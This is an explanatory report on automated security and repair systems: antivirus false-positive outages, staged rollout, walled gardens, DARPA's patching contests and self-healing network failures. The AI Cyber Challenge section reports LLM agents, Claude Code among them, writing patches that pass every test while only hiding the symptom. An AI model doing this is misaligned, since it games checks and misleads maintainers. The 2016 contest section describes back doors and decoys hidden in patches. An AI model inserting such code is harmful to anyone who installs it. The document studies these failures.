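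| Symantec, May 2007 | Two Windows system files | Quarantined them; computers would not restart | Tens of thousands of users | Corrected update after about 13 hours; repair through the Windows recovery console |
| McAfee 5958, April 2010 | svchost.exe | Quarantined it; restart loops and lost networks | Under 0.5 per cent of business customers | Withdrawn within five hours; about 30 minutes of work per computer |
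| Sophos, September 2012 | Programs that install updates | Quarantined, moved or deleted them | 35 per cent of users in South Africa, by a reseller's estimate | Quick correction; manual repair where the updater no longer ran |
| Webroot, April 2017 | Legitimate applications | Quarantined them | No total known | Rule live for 13 minutes; repair program after two days |
| Microsoft Defender, January 2023 | Mainly shortcuts | Deleted them | No total known | Corrected rule after a day; many shortcuts recreated by script |
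| Microsoft Defender, April 2026 | Two DigiCert root certificates | Quarantined them | No total known | Corrected update restored them |

The South African estimate comes from the head of Sophos's local partner, whom Tullett (2012), in *Sophos false positive causes chaos*, interviewed.

Vendors could usually stop a bad signature within hours, but this protected only machines that had not yet acted on it. The damaged ones needed a rollback, and in three cases the quarantine had removed something the rollback depended on: the network, the updater or the ability to start. The DigiCert mistake was easier to fix because the computers still worked and could undo it through an ordinary update. A mistaken quarantine does much less harm when software can reverse it remotely than when a person must repair the machine at the keyboard, even if both involve a single small file.

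Smaller errors have continued. In November 2025 Defender flagged harmless activity in PowerShell, a Windows tool for administrators, and in svchost.exe, the program that McAfee quarantined in 2010. York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025) reports that users saw repeated warnings and that webcams may have stopped working. WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Safe Links, the part of Defender that checks web addresses, was blocking ordinary Google links as malware.

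Vendors do not publish how often their programs quarantine something, so outsiders cannot turn the seven large outages into an error rate. Laboratory tests only partly fill this gap. AV-Comparatives, an independent testing organisation, counts how many clean files each product flags, but its *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) notes that such tests seldom find false alarms on very widespread files, because vendors have usually put these files on a safe list or fix the mistake very quickly. A product can therefore do well in the test and still cause an outage.

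### CrowdStrike and the risk of updating everyone at once

To its victims, the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 looked similar, but it had a different cause. CrowdStrike sent out a new content file for Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on computers and servers. The file described behaviour that Falcon should look for. According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, the new content called for 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read memory outside the permitted range. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment.

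The machines crashed while reading Falcon's instructions for detection, not because Falcon had mistaken a harmless file for a hostile one or decided to contain anything. A more precise detector or a person approving each quarantine would therefore not have helped. SC Media reported a much milder fault of this type in August 2026, when a bug made Defender's scans fail until Microsoft sent out a new signature update.

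Simultaneous rollout did contribute to both the crash and the antivirus outages. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had reached millions of machines, and many of those that had crashed could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Staff often had to delete the file by hand, as they had restored svchost.exe by hand in 2010. Some customers ran an older version of Falcon so that others would encounter new faults first, but this did not protect them because the setting applied to the program and not to its content files. CrowdStrike later promised to release content in stages and let customers control when they received it.

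In a staged release, the vendor sends an update to a small share of machines, waits, and continues only if they keep working. Had Webroot sent its rule to 1 per cent of its customers and waited an hour, the other 99 per cent would never have received it. But those 99 per cent would also wait an hour for protection whenever an update was sound, as nearly all updates are. Let q be the probability that an update is faulty, D the damage if it reaches everyone, and W the harm that attackers do if everyone's protection arrives late. If the first group is a share s of all machines and always reveals a fault, staging avoids an expected loss of (1 − s)qD and costs roughly (1 − s)W. It therefore pays when

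qD > W.

Suppose, for illustration, that one update in 10,000 is faulty and that a faulty one costs all customers together $1 billion. Staging an update is then worthwhile if the delay costs them less than $100,000. Delaying a routine signature for a rare virus would cost far less than that, but delaying one for a worm as fast as Slammer, which reached most of its victims in ten minutes, would cost more. A vendor might therefore reasonably stage most updates and still send a few to everyone immediately.

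The first group to receive a signature must also resemble the rest. Symantec's signature harmed only particular Chinese versions of Windows, which a small test laboratory might not have. A random 1 per cent of all customers would probably have included hundreds of computers running them.

Customers can stage updates themselves. McAfee's engineer advised administrators to install signature files late or to try them on a few machines first, and one administrator told the SANS Internet Storm Center that a test group like this had worked well. A delay of five hours would have avoided file 5958, but not Symantec's 2007 update, which went uncorrected for 13 hours. The administrator who recorded the engineer's advice asked what would happen if everybody delayed. If all customers wait for others to find the faults, nobody finds them, so protection is more reliable when the vendor chooses which customers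 receive an update first.

### Walled gardens

The best evidence that automatic quarantine can work comes from internet providers, which quarantine customers instead of files. Criminals often hijack home computers and other devices to form botnets, networks that send spam or flood websites with traffic. Some providers put an infected customer's connection in a "walled garden", where the customer can reach only a short list of websites. Trying to visit any other site brings up a page that explains the infection and how to remove it.

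In *Let Me Out!* (2018), Çetin, Altena and colleagues studied a walled garden at a European internet provider with several million customers. The provider relied on daily reports from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks hijacked machines. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 sites, including antivirus tools, Microsoft updates, webmail and online banking. They could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done. After two quarantines within 30 days, they had to ask the provider's staff instead. Anyone who did nothing got their connection back after 30 days.

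From April to October 2017 the provider quarantined 1,208 customers a total of 1,736 times. About two-thirds released themselves, which they could do without removing the infection. Even so, 71 per cent of them had cleaned it up during their first quarantine, and 48 per cent of those quarantined again were clean after the second. Customers who contacted support or waited for automatic release had even higher clean-up rates.

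All of these customers had been in quarantine, so the figures do not show how many infections would have disappeared anyway. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) addressed this with a control group in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, a study of Mirai, malware that infects cameras, routers and other household devices. They followed 220 customers across an observational phase and a randomised trial. In the trial, they assigned infected customers to the walled garden, to an email with the same advice or to a control group that received no notification. They then checked whether each customer's devices were still scanning the internet for other devices to infect.

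Ninety-two per cent of the quarantined customers were clean within 14 days. The email made no measurable difference. But between 58 and 74 per cent of infections also disappeared in the control group and in two comparison networks where nobody received a warning, probably because Mirai does not survive a restart of the device. The quarantine therefore accounts for a gain of roughly 18 to 34 percentage points, which is large for a measure that cuts off one household at a time. Only 5 per cent of the customers who had cleaned up were infected again in the following five months. The researchers could not explain this low rate, since devices in their laboratory were reinfected within minutes.

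Many customers succeeded without understanding the problem. In 76 telephone interviews and the provider's correspondence, the researchers found people who had scanned their PC for viruses when a different device was infected. *Let Me Out!* also records that some customers were angry at losing their connection, asked for a paid technician or threatened to leave. People who ran a business over a home connection were especially frustrated.

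The method also works before an infection. *Tell me you fixed it* followed 1,688 customers whose equipment answered certain network queries from anyone, which lets attackers use it to flood others with traffic. The problem was fixed by 87 per cent of those in quarantine, even though they too could release themselves.

Several features of the walled garden limit the harm from mistakes. The provider acts on evidence that a healthy machine seldom produces, such as an attempt to break into a decoy computer or contact with a server that researchers have taken over from a botnet. A customer quarantined by mistake can still use online banking and email, and can usually end the quarantine by filling in a form. This caution also means that many infections go unnoticed. The researchers' own sensors detected around 150 infected addresses a day on the provider's network, but the Shadowserver reports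 covered only about a tenth of them.

Providers also have little reason to expand the scheme. Quarantined customers call the help desk and sometimes cancel, while most of the benefit goes to strangers the botnet would have attacked. Hewlett-Packard's virus throttle had the same weakness, since it protected other machines but not the one running it.

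## Contests between machines that patch software, 2014–2025

A walled garden keeps an infected device away from other machines, but the flaw that let the attacker in remains until someone installs a patch. ClearView wrote patches automatically in 2009, though only for one browser in a laboratory. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) later tested automatic patching on a much larger scale in two contests, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016 and the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025. The entrants were cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, prove and patch software flaws without human help. The organisers recorded bad patches as well as good ones, so the contests provide error counts that security vendors rarely publish.

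### The Cyber Grand Challenge

More than 100 teams entered the first contest. In the qualifying round in June 2015, each system had 24 hours to examine 131 unfamiliar programs with planted flaws. It received only the machine code, not the source code that programmers write. For each program, it could return a patched replacement and a proof of vulnerability, which in this round was an input that demonstrated the flaw by crashing the program.

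The security company Trail of Bits reports in *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) that its system found flaws in 65 programs and rewrote 94, but finished ninth when only seven teams could advance to the final. Patches also had to keep programs running fast. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) recall in *Mechanical Phish* that one of the teams that crashed the most programs missed the final because its patches performed badly.

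The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven machines competed with no connection to outside networks, and their builders could not intervene. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the contest data, records 96 rounds in just over nine hours. The organisers introduced 82 challenge sets, each a small network service with at least one planted flaw, and every machine ran its own copy of each. In any round a machine could attack its rivals' copies, replace its own with a patched version or filter the traffic that reached it. An ordinary crash no longer counted as a proof, so the attacker had to control exactly how the program crashed or read four bytes of secret data from its memory.

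The services ran on DECREE, an operating system written for the contest. It offered programs seven basic operations, compared with more than 300 in Linux, so the machines' task was much easier than it would have been with real software.

The machines found flaws mainly by combining fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and keeps the ones that crash it or reach new code. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and solves equations to find values that lead the program down a particular path. It is slow, but it can find a password or checksum that random changes would almost never hit. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) reports that fuzzing uncovered 67 per cent of the bugs found by Mayhem, the machine built by Brumley's company ForAllSecure, often after symbolic execution had reached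 a promising part of the program.

Teams also had two ways to patch. A targeted patch adds a check where the flaw lies. Hardening, which does not require finding the flaw, makes many kinds of attack fail, for instance by encrypting the addresses to which the program returns after each subroutine. DARPA wanted targeted patches, so it penalised any extra time or memory, which hardening usually needs. But the organisers had padded each program with an unnecessary document and a calculation that read through it. The teams learned to remove both, which saved enough time and memory to offset what the hardening used.

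### How the scoring worked

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, who helped to design the contest, explain how it scored each service in each round:

score = availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 1. The organisers tested whether the service still did its job and measured how much time and memory it used, then took the worse of the two results. The first 5 per cent of extra time or memory carried no penalty. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the service during the round and 1 if at least one did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six rivals whose copies of the service the machine broke into. The published scores are the product of availability, security and evaluation, multiplied by 100.

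Replacing a service took it offline for one round, during which its availability, and therefore its whole score, was zero. Rivals could use that round to download the new version and look for flaws in it. Price and colleagues wanted the penalty to reflect the high cost of downtime in real organisations.

| One service in one round | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
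| Original program, no successful attack | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| Original program, at least one successful attack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Flawless patch, and the machine breaks into all six rivals | 1 | 2 | 2 | 400 |
| The round in which a new patch takes the service offline | 0 | – | – | 0 |

In the qualifying round, the organisers attacked every entry with their own proofs, and a machine that returned the original program scored zero. In the final, only the rivals attacked, so an unpatched service earned 200 points a round until a rival attacked it successfully.

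### A machine that did nothing would have come third

Rivals broke into only 20 of the 82 challenge sets. Chris Eagle, one of the organisers, wrote in 2017 that at least five of the 20 contained unintended flaws. The table's break-in counts come from *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), an account by the University of California, Santa Barbara team that built Mechanical Phish.

| Machine | Team | Final score | Sets it broke into | Sets on which rivals broke into it |
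|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | DeepRed | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | Disekt | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

Mayhem won the first prize of $2 million even though it was offline for most of the second half of the contest. Its last successful attack came in round 49. According to DARPA's published scores, it earned about 125,000 points in the remaining 46 rounds, within 0.3 per cent of what an idle machine would have earned. Xandra, which kept working, earned only about 1,500 more than Mayhem in those rounds. Mayhem had built its lead in the first half and had patched only ten programs.

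Team Shellphish calculated that a machine that connected but did nothing would have scored 255,678. The team assumed that once an exploit had worked against any competitor, it would have worked against the idle machine for as long as the service stayed in the contest. A separate calculation from DARPA's data, which counts only the rounds in which an exploit succeeded against a competitor, gives 258,500. With either score, the idle machine would have come third, ahead of five of the seven machines, and won $750,000.

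Both figures may be too high. A team might have held back an exploit because all its rivals had already patched the flaw, or tried it against them and failed. The same exploit could have worked against the idle machine, which would not have had the patch. Team Shellphish doubts that many teams held exploits back, since Mayhem had left most of its programs unpatched.

The result also depends heavily on how the organisers penalised break-ins. They penalised a break-in half as heavily as a round offline, which lasted less than six minutes. Many companies would accept six minutes of downtime to prevent a theft of customer data. If a service had scored nothing in a round when a rival broke into it, the idle machine's score would have fallen from 258,500 points to 232,600. By a rough calculation from Team Shellphish's counts, the idle machine would have come sixth of eight, and Xandra would have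 beaten Mayhem.

*Communications of the ACM* reported that one of the machines found and proved a flaw modelled on a notorious bug in the mail program Sendmail. Researchers had studied that bug because automatic tools kept missing it. Mayhem then played against human hackers at DEF CON that week and finished last of 15 teams, although Brumley notes that it was ahead of some of them for two of the three days.

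### What patching cost Mechanical Phish

Mechanical Phish broke into more services than any other machine, and rivals broke into fewer of its own services. It still came third because of how it patched. Its builders had considered patching only after an attack, but a few hours before the start they decided to patch every program as soon as possible. They expected rivals to break into about 70 per cent of the services, roughly the share that had crashed in the qualifying round.

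The machine produced patches for 78 of the 82 sets. It had to withdraw 17 of them (22 per cent), ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. In earlier tests on programs from the qualifying round, fewer than 2 per cent of patches had caused either problem, so the team had decided not to test patches for speed and function during the final.

A timing error added to the downtime. Mechanical Phish sometimes failed to detect that a round had ended and submitted a different patch for the same program in the next one, which took the service offline again. It made 107 submissions in all. Team Shellphish estimates that its machine lost about 17,000 points because of the rounds offline, more than the 15,590 points by which it trailed the winner.

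Mechanical Phish installed the most damaging single patch in round 39. The patch used so much of the processor that all the other patched services on the same computer appeared slow in rounds 40 and 41. When a patched service became too slow, Mechanical Phish restored the original program and never patched it again. It applied this rule to each service separately, so it withdrew every patch it had installed, including the sound ones. It earned 3,808 points in rounds 40 to 42, when an idle machine would have earned 8,700.

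Automatic rollback is usually a safeguard, and ClearView relied on it, but here it made a fault worse because one service had corrupted the measurements for all the others. Price and colleagues describe the same sequence of events at an unnamed team, and two other teams told Team Shellphish that they had seen services interfere with each other's scores.

Availability measurements were noisy even before any team had patched a service. In the first round of a new service, when all seven teams were running identical copies, Mechanical Phish averaged an availability score of 0.982 and the luckiest team averaged 0.999. Team Shellphish calculates that swapping the two teams' luck could have shifted their scores by 3.2 per cent relative to each other. Second and third place were only 2.9 per cent apart, so the ranking below Mayhem is partly due to chance.

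### When a patch pays

Team Shellphish recalculated Mechanical Phish's score under other strategies. If the machine had never patched but attacked as before, it would have scored 267,065 and come second. If it had patched a program only after using its own exploit against that program, it would have scored 271,506 and won. The second strategy reasonably assumes that if one machine can exploit a program, the others probably can too, or will copy the attack from their network traffic.

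A simplified version of the choice shows why timing mattered so much. Suppose that a machine has no exploit of its own for a service. A patch then costs 200 points for the round offline and saves 100 points for each later round in which a rival would have broken in. If π is the chance that rivals find a way in at all, and n the number of rounds in which they would use it, a flawless patch pays when

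100πn > 200, or n > 2/π.

At the 70 per cent rate the team assumed, n must exceed 2.9, so three rounds of successful attacks are enough to justify the patch. At the actual rate of 20 in 82, or 24 per cent, n must exceed 8.2. A service stayed in the contest for about 17 rounds on average, so rivals would have had to attack it successfully in about half of those rounds for the patch to be justified.

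DARPA's data show successful attacks on the 20 sets in about 13 rounds each, so an early, flawless patch would have saved about 320 points on average and lost 200. Team Shellphish's own explanation is that patching was a mistake because so few services were successfully attacked. But the low attack rate only made the potential gain small, and it became a loss because of broken patches, slow patches and repeated submissions.

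Waiting for an attack would have been better still, since a machine would then have taken the penalty for patching on 20 sets instead of 82. Price and colleagues consider this the best strategy for a contest with so few successful exploits. But it requires a machine to detect when a rival has broken in, which Team Shellphish found very hard. A crash might be an attack or an ordinary fault, and replaying the incoming traffic did not reliably reproduce what had happened. A machine that patched once it had its own exploit would have avoided this problem.

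Nguyen-Tuong, Melski and colleagues report in *Xandra* that their machine of the same name placed first in security, second in availability and fourth in attacking others. Team Shellphish suspects that Xandra recognised attacks and patched in response. Brumley, one of Mayhem's builders, explains that if a patch added more than 5 per cent overhead, it could be better to keep running the flawed program.

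These numbers come from applying the break-even rule to a case where the harm from a break-in and the harm from a restart are both known exactly. In a real company, the chance of an attack is uncertain, and a break-in may do thousands of times as much harm as a restart. One of the contest's findings still applies to companies, though. A patching system that looked almost faultless on old programs damaged more than a fifth of the new ones.

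### Decoys and back doors inside patches

Rivals could download every patched program, so some teams built traps into theirs. Wiens (2017), in *CGC Wrapup Video*, identifies Rubeus as the machine that added an obvious, easy-looking flaw as a decoy. The patched program checked which kind of processor it was running on and reached the flawed code only on the simulated computers that rivals used for analysis, never on the contest hardware. Rival machines therefore built exploits that worked in their own tests but failed against the real target.

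Thompson (2018), in *Effects of a Honeypot on the Cyber Grand Challenge Final Event*, found that some of Rubeus's rivals gave up working exploits to attack its decoy instead. But the code meant to steer the program around the decoy apparently contained a mistake. It crashed the services many times, so Rubeus lost availability points.

Several teams also hid back doors in their patches, which would have given them a way into any machine that copied the patch. Mechanical Phish did this, and also inserted an instruction that froze a widely used program for simulating computers. The organisers' display system froze when they tried to show an attack on one of these patches.

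Nobody installed a rival's patch during the final, so no team fell victim to the back doors. Price and colleagues also found no case of a team exploiting a flaw that another team's patch had accidentally introduced. This is weak evidence that the patches were safe, because Team Shellphish considered rivals' patches too dangerous to analyse in depth and knew of no team that had risked it. Outside a contest, the same tricks would threaten any system that installs patches from strangers after testing them only in a simulation.

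One team also found a way to harm its rivals' other services. After stealing the secret data, its exploit sent the program into an endless loop that used up the processor. Price and colleagues did not measure how many points the victims lost as a result, but they thought the tactic had merit because at least two teams had badly slowed their own services just by installing faulty patches.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

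For the second contest, DARPA and its counterpart for health research, ARPA-H, replaced the specially written programs with real open-source software. The teams could also use large language models, which did not exist in a useful form in 2016. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the August 2025 final using the organisers' database and the source code of all seven finalists. Members of the winning team and of the company that organised the contest took part in the study. Their involvement gave the study unusually good data, but they also had an interest in how the contest looks.

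The seven systems ran without human help for 142.7 hours. They worked on code from 24 projects, including the network analyser Wireshark and the file-transfer program curl. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most modelled on old ones but newly written, so that no language model could have learned the answers in training. Some tasks required a system to search a whole project, and others only a recent change to it. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

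A patch earned three to six points, more than any other single finding, while a proof of vulnerability earned one or two. Points fell by up to half as a deadline approached. A system also lost part of its score on any task where many of its submissions were wrong. The loss was negligible if 90 per cent of submissions were right, 6 per cent if half were, and 13 per cent if 40 per cent were.

All seven systems wrote patches in much the same way. A language model received the crash report, searched the code for the cause and proposed a change. The system then rebuilt the program and reran it on the input that had caused the crash to see whether it still crashed. Six of the seven also ran the project's own tests. If a check failed, the system passed the result back to the model and tried again.

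| Team | Final score | Patches counted | Share judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 33.3% |

Just under half of the patches (99 of 202) were correct. This average is misleading because Theori and Fuzzing Brain submitted most of their wrong patches in bursts on one or two tasks. Both sometimes patched suspected flaws they could not prove. Without the accuracy penalty, Theori would have finished second. Shellphish's patches were all correct, but its system filtered them strictly and submitted only 11.

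### Why stability decided the ranking

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to whether a system kept running. Team Atlanta scored in all seven phases of the final. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early, then almost stopped gaining points after the third and fourth phases. The probable cause was a Wireshark task with 47 test programs of about 20.9 gigabytes each, almost a terabyte in total, which may have filled the systems' disks. The logs are too incomplete to prove this.

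Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. After that, the system's only output was more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission code, even though it had found more flaws than most of its rivals. Team Atlanta's system silently missed every task from one Java project.

To find out how hard the tasks were, Zhang and colleagues ran some standard tools on each flaw separately in the laboratory. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws. A simple patching agent built on a language model fixed 31, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, fixed 33. A system that had just applied such tools reliably throughout the contest would have finished in the top three.

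Mayhem's failure in 2016 did much less harm to its score, because an idle machine still collected points for every service that nobody attacked. In 2025 a system that stopped working earned no further points. The later rule better reflects the situation of an organisation that depends on automatic patching, since flaws keep appearing after the patching system crashes.

### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

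The same laboratory experiment produced some of the best evidence on how automatic patches fail. Zhang and colleagues gave both agents a working proof of each flaw and let them try repeatedly. They kept the patches that passed every automatic check, which meant that the program compiled, the proof no longer crashed it and the functional tests succeeded. Two experts then read each of these patches and rejected 26 of the simple agent's 57 (46 per cent) and 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38 per cent).

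Many of the rejected patches removed the symptom without fixing the cause. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent would often set a fixed limit on the number of repetitions. The program then stopped in time for the test, but the underlying error remained, and a legitimate file that needed more repetitions would presumably fail. Shellphish had deliberately used a similar trick in the 2015 qualifying round. One of its tools found the instruction that crashed and inserted a check that made the program exit quietly instead. This satisfied the organisers' proofs, although a user would have lost the service either way.

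Other patches blocked one way to reach the flaw but left another open. In Mongoose, a small web server, the crash report pointed to the original source files, but the program under test was built from a single file that combined them. The agents corrected the original files and missed the combined one.

Some fixes changed what the program did. One, for the image library libavif, stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edge of pictures the wrong colour. Another, for a Java library that unpacks archives, was supposed to reject dangerous links between files, but it also rewrote harmless links to point to fixed locations on the disk. The projects' tests covered neither case.

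A few patches introduced new faults. In the networking program shadowsocks, one extra command stopped part of the encoding code from ever running. In systemd, which manages services on many Linux computers, an agent removed an instruction that releases memory, so the program would slowly use more and more memory. An operator might not notice such a leak for weeks and would have little reason to connect it with the patch.

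The better contest systems made fewer of these mistakes. Between 16 and 21 per cent of the patches from Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits were wrong, less than half the rate of the simple agent. The more accurate systems tended to replay several proofs of the same flaw, fuzz the patched program for a few minutes or ask a language model to criticise the patch. These methods look for failures that the original test could miss, but they don't check whether the program still does what its users want in situations that nobody thought to test.

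Every contest system and both agents failed on seven flaws, all in Java programs. Four were endless loops, which leave almost no trace of where the error is, whereas an ordinary crash usually points to a line of code.

### Judging a patch and installing it

In the AI Cyber Challenge, the systems sent their patches to the organisers for judging. No patch replaced a running service, so a wrong one could only lose points. It could not take a service offline, slow down neighbouring services or corrupt a customer's data. The contest therefore measured how often automatic patches are right, but not the harm caused by installing them without review, which the Cyber Grand Challenge had at least simulated.

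The two kinds of evidence can be combined in a version of the break-even rule. Let a be the chance that attackers exploit a flaw before a person has reviewed the patch, H the harm they would do, w the share of patches that are wrong and C the damage from installing a wrong one. If a wrong patch also fails to stop the attack, installing patches without review pays when

a(1 − w)H > wC.

If a is 24 per cent, as in the 2016 final, and 16 per cent of patches are wrong, immediate patching is justified only when an attack would do at least 0.8 times as much harm as a bad patch. If 46 per cent are wrong, the attack must do at least 3.5 times as much harm. For a public web server with a flaw that criminals are already exploiting, a is close to 1, so immediate patching is easy to justify even at the higher error rate. It is much harder to justify for a database on an internal network, where a is small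 and a subtle fault in a patch could damage records for weeks before anyone noticed.

### Automatic patching since the contest

During the final, the systems also found 25 previously unknown flaws in ten of the real projects and produced patches for 12 of those flaws. The organisers and two partner organisations reported the flaws privately to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software. The maintainers decide how to respond, so this use of automatic patching still requires human approval.

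The finalists released their code, but other developers cannot easily use it. The systems ran on clusters of rented computers with budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, whereas a small open-source project may need something that runs cheaply on one machine. Team Atlanta's university laboratory has started OSS-CRS, a project to adapt the contest systems for everyday use and let several of them work together.

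Language models have also improved greatly. The simple agent in the patching experiment used a version of Claude from February 2025, so that it would have no advantage over the contestants. Zhang and colleagues describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and other work from early 2026 as "striking" in both finding and repairing flaws, and they expect stronger models to allow much simpler systems than those of 2025. The error rates of 38 and 46 per cent are therefore probably out of date, but a stronger model does not by itself remove their cause, which is that a patch can pass every available test and still change something no test examines.

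## Networks that repair and protect themselves, 2018–2026

Besides flaws that a patch can fix, networks fail because cables break, power goes out and staff make mistakes. Operators of large networks let software handle many of these failures without waiting for a person. IBM popularised the idea in 2001 as "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that controls heartbeat and breathing. A self-healing network, in IBM's sense, detects its own faults and responds by rerouting traffic, restarting programs or disconnecting parts of itself.

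Most of the incidents in this section began with a fault or a mistake, not an attack. They are included because software took protective action without human approval. The evidence is better than for most security products because operators, a regulator and a parliament published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

### How self-healing works

Self-healing usually starts with a health check. A monitoring program sends each server a simple request every few seconds and treats the server as failed if several requests in a row go unanswered. The network may then restart the server or switch to a standby (failover). Routers, which direct traffic, exchange information about which addresses they can reach, so they can send data around a broken link without human help.

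Some components also shut themselves down to protect the rest of the network. For example, a router may disconnect when it receives more routes than a preset limit allows.

All of these methods can produce false positives. A server that does not answer a health check may have crashed, but it may also be working normally behind a broken connection.

### AT&T's "protect mode"

In its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, describes how a protective shutdown disconnected every customer of one of the country's largest mobile networks.

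At 2:42 a.m. Central time, during routine night maintenance, an AT&T employee added new equipment to the live network that another employee had misconfigured. Nobody had done the peer review that AT&T's procedures required. The next equipment in line lacked a control that would have contained the error, so it passed on the faulty traffic. At 2:45 the network entered "protect mode" and disconnected the radio towers from the systems that process calls and 5G data, to keep the fault from spreading.

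More than 125 million devices lost service across all 50 states. The outage blocked over 92 million calls, including more than 25,000 emergency calls to 911. It also cut off FirstNet, the service for police, firefighters and ambulance crews.

A phone that cannot register with its own network can normally still call 911 through any tower it finds. AT&T customers got through if their phones attached to another company's tower, but not if they attached to an AT&T tower, because it was still transmitting but had no working voice service.

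AT&T needed close to two hours to remove the faulty equipment. It restored FirstNet's infrastructure first, by 5 a.m. Then every phone tried to register again at once, which overwhelmed the registration systems. Engineers shut off access to those systems and restarted some of them. Registrations didn't return to normal until 12:30 p.m., and some 911 calls kept failing that afternoon.

Most customers waited less than the twelve hours usually given for the outage, a figure that describes the slowest part of the recovery. The Congressional Research Service's *AT&T Network Outage* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, cites AT&T's statement that three-quarters of its mobile customers could connect at around 5 a.m.

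The FCC blamed AT&T for the missing review, inadequate testing and the lack of a control that would have prevented the outage. It also found that AT&T had failed to prepare for the rush of registrations that would follow protect mode, though it did not object to protect mode itself. The report does not estimate the damage that the shutdown prevented, so H in the break-even rule is unknown. C was enormous, but without H outsiders cannot judge whether disconnecting everyone was better than letting the fault spread. AT&T could have avoided that choice by adding the missing control beforehand. After the outage, it took only 48 hours to scan its network for equipment without the control and add it.

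### Ninety routers with the same limit

Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications company, lost its entire network at 4:05 a.m. on 8 November 2023. Its parent company, Singtel, was upgrading software at a site in North America, so Optus received routing information through a different Singtel router. This information contained far more routes than usual. According to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*, almost 90 Optus routers exceeded a preset safety limit and disconnected themselves from the core of the network. The outage affected an estimated 10.2 million subscribers.

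iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings* quotes Optus's explanation that the limits were default settings from the manufacturer, Cisco. Cisco replied that the routers had performed as configured. There is also some outside evidence for the sequence of events. Gregory (2023) cites measurements by the internet company Cloudflare that show a jump in route announcements from Optus's network at the time.

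Optus had backup connections and had rehearsed router failures across entire states, but an executive admitted it had no plan for a nationwide outage, according to Reuters' *Australian telco Optus tells lawmakers it had no plan to address total outage* (2023). Backups protect against independent failures. If two routers each fail one day in a thousand for unrelated reasons, both fail on the same day only once in a million days. If they fail because they have the same limit and receive the same routes, they fail together one day in a thousand, and adding 88 more identical routers does not help.

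The shutdown was also hard to diagnose. Optus's chief executive told the Senate that the team had not known about the failsafe. Engineers spent about six hours pursuing six theories, including an attack and a fault in their own overnight work. They reversed that work, but this did not fix the problem. They then had to restart about 100 devices at 14 sites.

Optus first told the Senate that 229 emergency calls had failed and later corrected this to at least 2,697. A government review found that the calls probably failed because parts of the 3G network stayed on after the 4G and 5G towers lost the core network and automatically stopped transmitting. Phones near a 3G tower therefore stayed with Optus instead of looking for a competitor that could connect the call. At both Optus and AT&T, customers would have been safer if the shutdown had included every tower.

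Optus said that its routers could not handle so many routes, so a higher limit might not have saved the network. Without the failsafe, the routers might have crashed instead. In response, Optus reconfigured its gateways so that large routing changes no longer spread through the network, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*.

### A 43-second break and a 24-hour recovery

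GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, suffered a longer disruption from a much smaller fault. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) explains that maintenance work disconnected its main US East Coast data centre from its network hub for 43 seconds. GitHub kept copies of its databases on both coasts, and a program called Orchestrator chose which copy would accept changes. The Orchestrator instances outside the data centre could still reach each other and formed a majority, so they chose the West Coast copies to accept changes.

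When the connection returned, GitHub's software began saving new data on the West Coast. But the East Coast databases held a few seconds of changes that had never reached the West Coast, including 954 in one of the busiest groups of servers. Each coast now had data that the other lacked, so switching back would have lost some of it. The software on the East Coast also ran too slowly when every change had to cross the country.

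Alerts went off two minutes after the break, and engineers took eight more minutes to see that the databases were in an unexpected arrangement. By the time they were working on a recovery, the West Coast databases had accepted nearly 40 minutes of new data. The engineers decided to keep all the data and rebuild the East Coast databases from backups, some of them several terabytes. Service remained degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the original break.

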